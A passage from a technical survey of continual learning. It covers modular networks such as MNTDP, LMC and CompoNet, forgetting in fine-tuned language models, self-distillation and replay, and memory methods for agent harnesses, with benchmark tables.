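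The difficulty is finding a good path. With ten modules for each of seven positions, there are ten million. Veniat, Denoyer and Ranzato (2020), in *Efficient Continual Learning with Modular Networks and Task-Driven Priors*, search only a few of them with a method called MNTDP. It takes these steps for each new task:

1. It passes the new data through the path of every earlier task and checks how well the resulting features classify the data by nearest neighbours.
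2. It selects the earlier path with the best result.
3. It trains several candidates that keep the lower part of this path and replace the upper part with new modules. One keeps all but the top module, another all but the top two, and so on.
4. It keeps the candidate with the lowest loss on validation data and adds its new modules to the library.

Veniat and colleagues built the CTrL test streams because existing tests could not measure transfer well. On the usual digit and CIFAR-100 streams, MNTDP shared no modules, so it was the same as training separate networks. In most CTrL streams, the last task is a variant of the first, with unrelated tasks in between. The table shows the gain in accuracy on the last task, in percentage points, over a network trained on that task alone.

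| Last task in the stream | MNTDP | Progressive networks | EWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First task with much less data | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| First task with much more data | 0 | −20 | −30 |
| First task with its labels shuffled | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| First task with a new background colour | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Unrelated to earlier tasks | 0 | −10 | −40 |

MNTDP gained most when the last task had little data and could reuse old modules, and it lost nothing when the tasks were unrelated. Progressive networks did worse on unrelated tasks, probably because every new column has links from all the old ones, useful or not. MNTDP failed to transfer when the background colour changed, because the lowest module needed to change and its search always keeps the lower modules and replaces the upper ones.

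Training several candidates made MNTDP use about five times as much computation as training separate networks. On a stream of 100 tasks, however, its accuracy was 18 points higher, and it used less than half the memory.

MNTDP needs a task label to look up the right path. Ostapenko, Rodríguez and colleagues (2021), in *Continual Learning via Local Module Composition*, remove this requirement by giving each module its own test of whether an input is familiar. In most layers, the test is a small decoder that tries to rebuild the module's input from its output. The decoder has trained on the same data as the module, so a low error suggests that the input is of a kind the module knows. The layer's output is an average of its modules' outputs, with weights

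$$w_m = \frac{e^{-\ell_m}}{\sum_n e^{-\ell_n}}$$

where $\ell_m$ is the rebuilding error of module $m$. If two modules have errors of 0.5 and 2.5, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12.

LMC adds a new module to a layer when the input is unusually different from what every existing module in that layer was trained on. It first trains the new module to produce outputs similar to the inputs the modules above it were trained on, so that those modules remain usable.

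The table compares average accuracy on the CTrL streams. The MNTDP version without labels chooses the path with the most confident output.

| Last task in the stream | LMC, no label | MNTDP, no label | MNTDP, label given | Separate networks, label given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much less data | 67.2% | 41.9% | 66.3% | 62.7% |
| Much more data | 62.2% | 43.2% | 62.6% | 63.2% |
| Labels shuffled | 55.1% | 37.9% | 65.8% | 63.1% |
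| New background colour | 68.5% | 32.7% | 67.9% | 63.1% |
| Unrelated | 63.5% | 35.1% | 64.0% | 63.9% |

LMC did about as well without task labels as MNTDP did with them, except when the class labels were shuffled. In that case, the first and last tasks contain the same images with different answers, so no method could succeed without task labels. Ostapenko and colleagues also note that assuming images that arrive together belong to the same task can make the problem easier.

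Module selection becomes less reliable as the library grows. On 100 tasks, a version of LMC that received the label only for its output layer reached 63.9% accuracy with 32 modules, while MNTDP reached 68.9% with 142. Using a separate network of this kind for each task would take 400 modules. When Ostapenko and colleagues let LMC grow to 98 modules, its accuracy fell to about 61%.

### Shared lower layers and new upper ones

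MNTDP assumes that tasks share low-level features, such as edges and textures, and differ in how they combine them. The layer-freezing experiments of Ramasesh and colleagues support this, and so does STAM, which needed fewer new centroids for small patches than for large ones.

Rusu and colleagues measured which layers of a progressive network rely on the old column. An agent trained on Pong and then on a mirror-image version reused the old image-processing layers but relearned the layer above them, because the paddle and ball were in different places. On a zoomed version, it reused only the lowest layer. On a noisy version, it had to relearn some low-level features as well, perhaps because the old ones did not work well on noisy images. When the noisy version came first and the clean one second, all the image-processing layers transferred.

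Lower layers therefore transfer well only if the first task was varied enough. PackNet's results on cars show the same thing. Training only a new output layer on ImageNet features gave four times the error of a network that could also adapt its lower layers.

Hierarchical Temporal Memory (HTM), which Jeff Hawkins and the company Numenta based on a theory of the cortex, adds parameters on a smaller scale. It learns to predict the next item in a sequence. Each of its cells has many segments, modelled on the branches of a neuron, and each segment recognises one earlier pattern of activity. When an input arrives that no segment predicted, HTM usually grows a new segment and leaves the others unchanged. It can therefore learn that B follows A in one sequence and X follows A in another without confusing the two. HTM does weaken segments that make wrong predictions, so old segments are not completely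 fixed. Much of the work on HTM has used a single level rather than a hierarchy.

The Thousand Brains Project, which grew out of Numenta, is developing a related system called Monty, which consists of many copies of one learning module. Each copy can build models of whole objects from what a sensor detects at different positions, and the modules pool their evidence about which object is present. A module that finds no match can store a new model beside the old ones, much as an online clustering method adds a centroid.

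### Growing more slowly

In *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Malagón, Ceberio and Lozano (2024) connect new modules to old ones more efficiently by using the old modules' final outputs instead of their hidden layers. Each module is a policy, a network that chooses an agent's actions. A new module receives the current state of the game and the actions that every earlier module proposes. It computes a weighted average of these proposals, with weights that depend on the state, and adds a correction from a small network of its own.

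The module applies the same weight matrices to every earlier proposal, so its size doesn't depend on how many there are. The total number of parameters therefore grows linearly with the number of modules. Computation still grows quadratically in theory because every module processes all the earlier proposals, but Malagón and colleagues saw no quadratic growth in running time with up to 300 tasks.

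The CompoNet method was tested on 20 robot-arm tasks and on versions of two Atari games, ten of Space Invaders and seven of Freeway. The table shows the final average success rate, from 0 to 1.

| Method | Robot arm | Space Invaders | Freeway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive networks | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| PackNet | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Fine-tuning, saving a copy after each task | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
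| CompoNet | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

CompoNet was best or tied for best throughout, but its lead on the robot arm is tiny compared with the variation between results. A simple baseline that saves a copy of the fine-tuned network after each task did just as well on Space Invaders, and it beat both progressive networks and PackNet on the two games. Like CompoNet, it grows linearly and forgets nothing. Its one clear weakness is that the next task always starts from the most recent copy, even when an older one would be more useful.

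In a separate test, Malagón and colleagues gave CompoNet five earlier modules that produced only random actions. It still learned the new game about as fast as a network trained from scratch.

*LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts* (2026) keeps the columns of a progressive network but makes the links between them smaller. A full link between two layers of width $d$ needs $d^2$ weights. The paper replaces it with two thin matrices that pass the features through only $r$ numbers and need $2rd$ weights in total. With a width of 512 and $r = 8$, a link shrinks from 262,144 weights to 8,192. Each earlier column also has a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that scales its contribution, so the new column can ignore unrelated skills. The number of possible links still grows quadratically with the number of columns.

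### Choosing a module without a task label

Most of these methods assume that the network receives a label identifying the current task. Without one, it has to infer which column, mask or path to use, and a wrong choice usually produces a wrong answer.

Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, split the class-incremental problem into two parts. The probability that an image $x$ belongs to class $j$ of task $k$ is

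$$P(\text{class } j, \text{task } k \mid x) = P(\text{class } j \mid \text{task } k, x)\; P(\text{task } k \mid x)$$

Accuracy behaves in roughly the same way. If a network is right 95% of the time when given the task, and identifies the task 60% of the time, its class-incremental accuracy is about 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. Perfect accuracy within tasks would raise this only to 0.60, while identifying the task 80% of the time would raise it to 0.76.

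Freezing old parameters prevents forgetting, but it doesn't teach the network to distinguish classes from different tasks. On CIFAR-10 split into five tasks, HAT reached 96.7% accuracy when told which task each image came from, but 62.7% when it had to choose among all ten classes. The part of the network selected by the mask for aeroplanes and cars was trained only to tell those two apart, and nothing in its training discouraged it from giving an image of a ship a high score for either class.

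Kim and colleagues proved that identifying the task is closely tied to out-of-distribution detection, or recognising inputs unlike the training data. If each task's part of the network can reject images from other tasks, the right part is easy to find. They therefore trained HAT and SupSup with CSI, an existing detection method that uses rotated copies of the training images as examples of unfamiliar inputs. The table shows class-incremental accuracy.

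| Method | Stored images | CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | Tiny ImageNet, 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAT | 0 | 62.7% | 41.1% | 29.8% |
| HAT with CSI | 0 | 87.8% | 63.3% | 47.1% |
| SupSup | 0 | 62.4% | 44.6% | 36.5% |
| SupSup with CSI | 0 | 86.0% | 65.1% | 45.7% |
| DER++ (replay) | 200 or 2,000 | 66.0% | 53.7% | 30.5% |

Better detection put both methods well ahead of replay without storing any images. CSI also improved accuracy within tasks, from 84.0% to 92.0% for HAT on CIFAR-100, but this explains only a small part of the gain. Lin, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction*, argue that ordinary detectors still leave useful information unused. A continual learner may have stored examples and models of its other tasks, so it can compare how well an image fits one task with how well it fits the rest.

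Expert Gate (2017), one of several other methods for selecting a module, trains a separate autoencoder for each task and chooses the task whose autoencoder rebuilds the image best. Kim and colleagues report that it reached only 43.2% on the class-incremental digits.

SupSup finds the mask by blending all the masks equally and computing how the uncertainty of the output would change if each mask had slightly more weight. It picks the mask that would reduce the uncertainty fastest. This takes a single gradient calculation and worked for 2,500 versions of MNIST with differently scrambled pixels. On CIFAR-10, where images from different tasks look much more alike, Kim and colleagues found that it gave 50.2%, worse than comparing the scores from all the masks.

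*Continual Learning with Self-Organizing Maps* (Bashivan, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2019) uses a self-organising map to select units in an ordinary layer. How strongly each unit responds depends on the distance between the input and the matching unit in the map, so tasks share units only when they are similar. After 20 tasks of scrambled digits, the network reached 85.4%, close to EWC's best of 84.8%, without storing images or using task labels. However, this map had been trained in advance on unlabelled images from all 20 tasks, which a continual learner would not have. With a map trained only on ordinary digits, accuracy fell to 65.9%. On rotated digits it fell from 79.1% to 59.1%, below the 64.4% of a network with no protection against forgetting.

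*HiCL* (Kapoor, Mackey and colleagues, 2025) models its selector on the hippocampus. Each task has its own small network, called an expert, whose first layer keeps only its most active 5% of units. HiCL stores the running average of this layer's output as the expert's prototype. At test time, it passes an image through the first layer of every expert and selects the expert whose output is most similar to its prototype.

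On CIFAR-10 with 200 stored images per task, HiCL chose the right expert for 63.2% of images. It classified 92.6% correctly when it was given the task and 60.6% when it was not. Multiplying 63.2% by 92.6% gives 58.5%, so the rule of thumb slightly underestimates accuracy here, probably because images that are easy to assign are also easy to classify. Without a training step that pushes the prototypes apart, class-incremental accuracy fell to about 19%, though accuracy with the task given hardly changed. Storing 5,000 images per task raised correct selection only to 64.1%.

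The component that selects modules can also forget. Ostapenko and colleagues tested a network with frozen modules and one trainable controller that combined them for all tasks. Its average accuracy on the first CTrL stream was 29.5%, compared with 63.6% when each task had its own controller and the task label was given. Similarly, Kang, Gu and colleagues (2026) found in *Harness Continual Learning* that an agent built on a frozen language model forgot earlier skills when the memory and routing rules around it kept changing.

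### How modular networks meet the requirements

| Method | What a new task adds | Growth with the number of tasks | Needs the task label at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive networks | A column and links from all earlier ones | Quadratic | Yes |
| PackNet, HAT | A mask, and weights from a fixed supply | Small, until the supply runs low | Yes |
| SupSup | A mask | Linear, but small | No |
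| MNTDP | New upper modules, if needed | Slower than linear for related tasks | Yes |
| LMC | New modules for unfamiliar inputs | Slower than linear for related tasks | No |
| CompoNet | One module | Linear | Yes |

Modular networks resist forgetting better than any other family if the task is known. Apart from hybrids such as HiCL, they also work without old data. Fresh modules should help against loss of plasticity too, since they start from random weights. In PackNet, by contrast, each new task has fewer free weights than the last.

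These methods do less well on online learning, because PackNet trains, prunes and retrains on each task, and MNTDP trains several candidates on the same data. Most also need to know when a new task begins, because that is when they freeze the old parameters. SupSup can do without this information by adding a mask whenever it cannot tell which existing one fits, but Wortsman and colleagues tested this on scrambled digits, where the tasks are easy to tell apart.

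All of these designs are limited by memory. Sharing modules slows growth when tasks are related, but the theoretical results on memory suggest that a stream of unrelated tasks still requires new parameters for each one. A fixed-size network does not grow, but it eventually runs out of room for new tasks.

Forward transfer is a strength, at least for the module libraries and CompoNet, but backward transfer is almost impossible. Suppose a network learns to recognise cars and later, in a task about lorries, learns a better wheel detector. The frozen car classifier can't use this detector, because connecting them would require training new weights on images of cars, which the learner no longer has.

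LMC can improve on an earlier task without changing old parameters when that task returns with more data. In one CTrL stream, the first task has little data and the last is the same task with much more. LMC selects modules by how familiar the input is, not by a task label, so it also used the last task's modules for the first task's images. Accuracy on earlier tasks rose by an average of 2.3 points.

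## Continual learning in language models and agents

Researchers developed most of the methods above on small image classifiers that began with little knowledge. A large language model, which predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, starts with broad knowledge in its weights. Its developers pretrain it on a huge body of text before training it to follow instructions.

After that, the model can keep learning in two ways. Its developers can change the weights by training on new data, or they can leave the weights fixed and store text, such as notes or instructions, outside the model for the surrounding software to add to its input. The second way works because language models can follow instructions and imitate examples in their input without further training, an ability called in-context learning.

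*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes both with one formula:

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $s$ is everything stored outside them, $e$ is the new experience and $U$ is the learning procedure. A change to either $\theta$ or $s$ can make the system forget.

### Forgetting during fine-tuning

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, trained models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on five writing tasks in a row, such as simplifying text and composing headlines. They also tested general abilities that the new training did not cover. The table shows accuracy before the first task and after the last.

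| Model | General knowledge | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ, 1.1 billion parameters | 27.2% → 23.8% | 36.8% → 27.3% |
| BLOOMZ, 7.1 billion | 33.1% → 25.6% | 48.8% → 33.1% |
| BLOOM, 7.1 billion | 29.4% → 24.8% | 38.3% → 31.6% |
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 37.3% → 24.1% | 41.4% → 27.6% |
| Alpaca, 7 billion | 39.3% → 29.9% | 44.5% → 37.6% |

Most of the models ended up at 25% on the knowledge questions, the score expected from guessing among four answers. Luo and colleagues reported that larger models forgot more, but the larger BLOOMZ models lost more mainly because they started with higher scores. They also concluded that earlier training on varied instructions protects a model from forgetting. Alpaca, which is LLaMA with such training, did retain more than LLaMA, but BLOOMZ, which is BLOOM with such training, lost more than BLOOM.

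Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, studied almost 30 combinations of model and further training that reflect common practice. They compared answers to individual questions before and after training, because averages can hide losses. For example, a model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly before training and 70 afterwards may have lost 18 answers and gained 8, and knowing a new fact doesn't make up for forgetting an old one. Some of the 18 lost answers would have been lucky guesses. With four options per question, their correction for guessing puts the expected number at about 2.

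They found far less forgetting than earlier studies had. Training on a specialised subject, on instructions or on reasoning usually caused low to moderate losses. The largest losses were on questions about culture and factual knowledge. Reasoning training also brought large gains in maths and logic. Larger models generally forgot less, whereas Luo and colleagues had found the opposite.

A wrong answer doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Harmon and colleagues saw models tuned for programming answer a question about a US president and then continue with code, which made the answer hard to find. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes related work on "spurious forgetting", where a model no longer responds properly but keeps the underlying knowledge. In that work, freezing the lowest layers largely prevented the problem.

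Tests before and after training also miss changes in between. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) proposes adding up every rise and fall in a model's success on each question. If success goes from 60% to 20% and back to 50%, the net loss is 10 points, but the model lost 40 and regained 30. This temporary drop is the language-model counterpart of the stability gap.

### Why reinforcement learning may forget less

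Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce answers that someone else wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. *RL's Razor* compared the two on a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters that learned maths, chemistry or tool use. The comparison used dozens of models trained with different settings, so that forgetting could be measured at equal performance on the new task. Scores on older benchmarks barely changed as reinforcement learning improved the new skill, but they fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply when the new skill was maths.

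The proposed explanation is that reinforcement learning moves the model's answers less. Suppose a classifier sees a 4 and gives a probability of 0.6 to 4, 0.2 to 8 and 0.2 to the odd digits. The new task accepts any even digit as correct. Reinforcement learning removes the odd answers and keeps the proportions of the rest, which gives 0.75 to 4 and 0.25 to 8. A supervised learner whose label happens to be 8 ends with a probability of 1 for 8. Both now solve the task perfectly. The distance from the old probabilities $p$ to the new ones $q$ is

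$$\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

The distance is log(1/0.8) = 0.22 for reinforcement learning and log(1/0.2) = 1.61 for the supervised learner. No perfect solution has a distance below 0.22, and *RL's Razor* proves that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning converges to this nearest solution.

The researchers tested the idea on a small network that had learned digits and clothing and was then trained only on the odd-or-even task. The distance measured on the new task, with $p$ and $q$ swapped, accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%, even when they weighted each change by importance, as elastic weight consolidation does. In language models, the distance accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

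Reinforcement learning isn't essential for limiting forgetting. Supervised training on labels chosen to minimise the distance caused even less forgetting, and a language model trained on the answers of a reinforcement-learned model did as well as that model. A simplified form of reinforcement learning that ignored wrong answers also caused little forgetting, so the benefit doesn't come from penalising them.

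The evidence at larger scale is mixed. Harmon and colleagues saw similar patterns of forgetting after both kinds of training, but their models differed in data and recipe and weren't compared at equal new-task performance. *CapTrack* found that instruction fine-tuning caused the most forgetting and direct preference optimisation caused little, even though direct preference optimisation usually learns from a fixed set of better and worse answers. Who writes the answers may therefore matter less than how much they differ from the model's own. *RL's Razor* doesn't explain why a large shift on the new task damages old ones, and its language models were of moderate size.

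### Self-distillation

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, and often there are only examples of good ones. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use a model as its own teacher:

1. The model receives a question and writes its own answer. In this role it is the student.
2. The teacher, a slowly updated average of the student, receives the same question together with an expert's answer. For each token the student wrote, it computes the probabilities it would have given to every possible token.
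3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

If $x$ is the question and $c$ the expert's answer, the loss is in principle $\text{KL}(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|x,c))$, though swapping the two terms worked better in practice. The student learns from the example while training on text it generates itself, which keeps it near its old behaviour. On a tool-use test, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 42% of problems alone and all of them when it saw the expert's answer. The teacher's answers were also about half as far from the original model's answers as a supervised fine-tuned model's answers were.

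Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on science questions, tool use and medical reasoning in turn. With their method, the model kept each skill while it learned the next, whereas with supervised fine-tuning, each skill declined as soon as training on the next began. They also taught the model facts from Wikipedia articles it had never seen, about natural disasters in 2025. Their indirect questions were about the disasters' consequences, such as which countries had needed aid.

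| Method | Direct questions, every detail correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Unchanged weights, with the right article in the input | 91% | 100% |

Self-distillation takes about four times as long as supervised fine-tuning. It also depends on in-context learning, which small models do badly. On science questions, it did worse than supervised fine-tuning for a 3-billion-parameter model, but better by four points at 7 billion parameters and by seven at 14 billion. Some forgetting remained, and the method worked poorly for turning a model that answers directly into one that reasons step by step.

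In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), a student model given supervised training on the teacher's successful answers to programming problems learned less and forgot more than one trained on its own.

### Replay without stored data

*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that the older remedies are hard to apply to language models, partly because the original training data may be unavailable. But a language model can generate text much like its training data. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) traces the use of such text for replay to LAMOL, a 2019 method.

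Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, simplified the idea. Before training on new data, they save a copy of the model and have it generate text from only a start-of-text marker. As in other distillation methods, they then penalize the model during training when its predictions on this text differ from the saved copy's.

A small model learned addition, reversing digits, sorting digits and a second kind of addition, in that order. It lost its earlier skills completely with ordinary training and none of them with this replay. When Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was trained to write Verilog, a language for designing chips, replay almost eliminated its losses on three tests of science and general knowledge. Replaying text from another model's training data worked equally well with the penalty. Ordinary next-token training on that text caused more forgetting than no replay,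 probably because the model then had to learn the unfamiliar text as well.

The model's capacity limits this method. Marek and colleagues pretrained two models of 6 million parameters, one on about 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000. The first could then learn Spanish without losing English. The second had no spare capacity, so it lost some English with every gain in Spanish. Some small models that are cheap to run are trained on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, so these may be the hardest to update.

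Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, distinguish two kinds of forgetting that replay might prevent. A model can stop producing an old kind of answer, or it can keep producing it while the answer gradually changes. They show that, under the supervised fine-tuning objective, replay protects old behaviour only if it changes the mix of training data. Practitioners already do this; the *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning an open model, Nemotron 3 Super, on new data mixed with some of its original training data and its own earlier outputs.

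### How an agent learns outside its weights

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, for example by querying a database or calling software tools. Its harness is everything around the model, including instructions, stored notes, skill files and control code. ReasoningBank, one method for improving the harness, works as follows:

1. **Write.** After each task, the system condenses what happened into a short note. For example, a failed booking might produce the note "ask for the travel date before calling the booking tool".
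2. **Retrieve.** When a new request arrives, the system compares its embedding with those of earlier requests and picks the note from the most similar one.
3. **Use.** It adds the note to the model's input, and the model reads it together with the request.

Two other methods rewrite parts of the harness that apply to every task. GEPA revises a strategy section in the agent's instructions. Meta-Harness lets a coding agent edit the instructions, notes, skill files and control code, and keeps an edit only if it improves accuracy on the current kind of task.

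### Agents on a changing stream

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, tested these three methods with Gemini 3.6 Flash, whose weights stayed fixed. They built four streams from database queries, requests that need software tools, and simulated science experiments. Each stream contained 50 tasks of one kind, then 50 of the next, with no signal that the kind had changed. After each block, they tested the agent on separate tasks of every kind, including kinds it had not yet seen.

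The table shows averages over the four streams, in percentage points relative to the original harness. Losses include both drops on task types that had not yet appeared and forgetting of earlier ones.

| Method | Gain at the end of the stream | Gain right after each block | Losses outside the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | 2.5 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| GEPA | 3.7 | 6.2 | 4.3 |
| Meta-Harness | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.1 |

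The agents forgot most severely when two kinds of task looked alike but needed opposite behaviour. In one block, requests lacked some information and the agent had to ask the user for it. In the next, the requests were complete and asking was a mistake. GEPA gained 15.5 points on the first kind, then rewrote its instructions during the second block and kept only 2.5. ReasoningBank deleted nothing, but its gain fell from 12.5 points to 4.5. By the end, it retrieved a note from the wrong block for 52% of the incomplete requests. The requests were as similar across the two blocks as within them, so no similarity threshold could have separated the two kinds.

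Experience from earlier tasks often lowered agents' scores on new kinds of tasks. GEPA's rules from the science experiments lowered accuracy by 5.5 points on tool requests, which the agent had not yet seen. ReasoningBank also lowered scores on unseen tasks because it always retrieves the nearest note, even when none is relevant.

Interleaving the four kinds of task in Chen and colleagues' longest stream cut GEPA's final gain from 5.8 points to 0.9, even though mixing tasks prevents forgetting in gradient descent. Rules for all four kinds must share the space in one set of instructions, whatever order they arrive in.

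Small differences in these results may be noise. After the block of science experiments, the system added no more science notes, and every later test on science tasks retrieved a science note. ReasoningBank's gain on those tasks still rose from 1.9 points to 5.3, even though nothing relevant to them had changed.

The October 2026 *Continual Learning Exam* covers longer professional work. Its 120 tasks come from 89 professions, and each task has five assignments that build on one another. In one task, an agent reviews a chip design, diagnoses a bug in it, fixes the bug, checks the design's security and writes a notice for customers. The agent must pass each assignment to reach the next, and it keeps its notes and skills from one task to the next while the model's weights stay fixed. The developers tested 17 combinations of model and harness, first with one attempt per assignment and then with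 a second attempt after feedback.

The best combination, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 42.2% of the assignments with one attempt and 47.7% with two. It completed all five assignments in 23.3% of the tasks. The median improvement from the second attempt was 5.3 points. With two attempts, the same six models passed an average of 28.2% of the assignments in a harness called Hermes-Agent but 16.8% in another called OpenClaw.

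These scores are a poor measure of continual learning. To pass an assignment, an agent must satisfy every item on a checklist that averages 27 items, so an agent that met each one independently 97% of the time would pass only about 44% of assignments. Gains on a second attempt also partly reflect the feedback agents receive. To isolate what agents carry over between tasks, the developers would have to compare them with copies whose notes are erased before each task, a comparison they describe but did not run. The main protocol also doesn't include retesting on finished tasks, so it can't detect forgetting.

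### Guarding the harness

An agent can check for forgetting before it accepts a change. Kang and colleagues' method keeps a set of earlier test cases and counts how many the current harness solves but the revised one would fail. It rejects the revision if this number exceeds a limit. They tested the method with a 9-billion-parameter model on six kinds of simulated household tasks.

| Method | Final success rate | Average forgetting |
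|---|---|---|
| Unchanged harness | 47.1% | – |
| MemRL, an existing memory method | 60.7% | 1.8% |
| Guarded changes, no losses allowed | 61.7% | 2.6% |
| Guarded changes, unlimited losses allowed | 63.0% | 10.9% |

The limit controls forgetting as intended, but the guarded method barely outperformed MemRL and has to keep old examples for the check, much like a replay method.

### Measured against the requirements

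External memory is far better than fine-tuning for online learning. An agent can write a note after one task and use it in the next, whereas fine-tuning normally needs a batch of examples and a separate training run. External memory also doesn't need task boundaries, though Chen and colleagues' results suggest that recognising a change would help.

A memory store that only adds notes doesn't overwrite old ones, but an old note can stop ranking high enough for the system to retrieve it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "functional forgetting" for this. Knowledge stored in a model's weights avoids this particular problem because it doesn't need to be retrieved.

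Both approaches are limited by resources. The weights have a fixed size and can store only so much. Notes accumulate, and searching them becomes slower and less accurate. Condensing them saves space but loses detail. During one of Chen and colleagues' streams, GEPA reduced seven sections of advice about databases from 3,386 characters to 1,034, and the gain on one of the databases disappeared.

Self-generated replay satisfies the ban on old data, with the same privacy caveat as generated images. An outside store holds records of past work, but an engineer can find and delete a particular record, which is much easier than removing one fact from a set of weights.

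The evidence on transfer favours changing the weights, though the results come from different tests. Self-distillation raised accuracy on indirect questions to 98%, while Chen and colleagues' agents often got worse at tasks they had not yet seen.

### Whether outside memory is enough

Those who think external memory is enough can point to the disaster questions above, where a model with unchanged weights and the right article beat every form of training. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* argues that continual learning doesn't require changing the weights. Fine-tuning is expensive, can damage general abilities and is hard to undo. An external store can grow without a larger model, and people can inspect and correct it. It may also remain usable after a change of model. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies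 that move to a new base model have to rebuild the abilities they had trained into the old one.

One argument for changing weights is that retrieval can fail. The experiment above avoided this problem because the researchers supplied the correct article for every question, but in Chen and colleagues' hardest stream, about half of the retrieved notes came from the wrong kind of task. A model that has learned something in its weights can use it without a search, even when nothing in the question resembles the original source. Many skills are also hard to write down. Jiang and colleagues compare general models with versions trained further for programming, cybersecurity, medicine, finance and law, and the specialised versions do better on most tests in their fields.

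The disagreement depends largely on how good retrieval can become. If a system could reliably recognise which past experience applies, it would have little reason to risk forgetting by updating its weights with facts that change often. Skills an agent uses constantly are better candidates for training, since it would otherwise have to read the same instructions every time.

Some systems combine the two by putting new experience in an outside store and later training the part that proves stable and useful into the weights, much as STAM moves a centroid into long-term memory after enough matches. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* lists open questions for such systems, including when to move a note into the weights and which should prevail when the two conflict.
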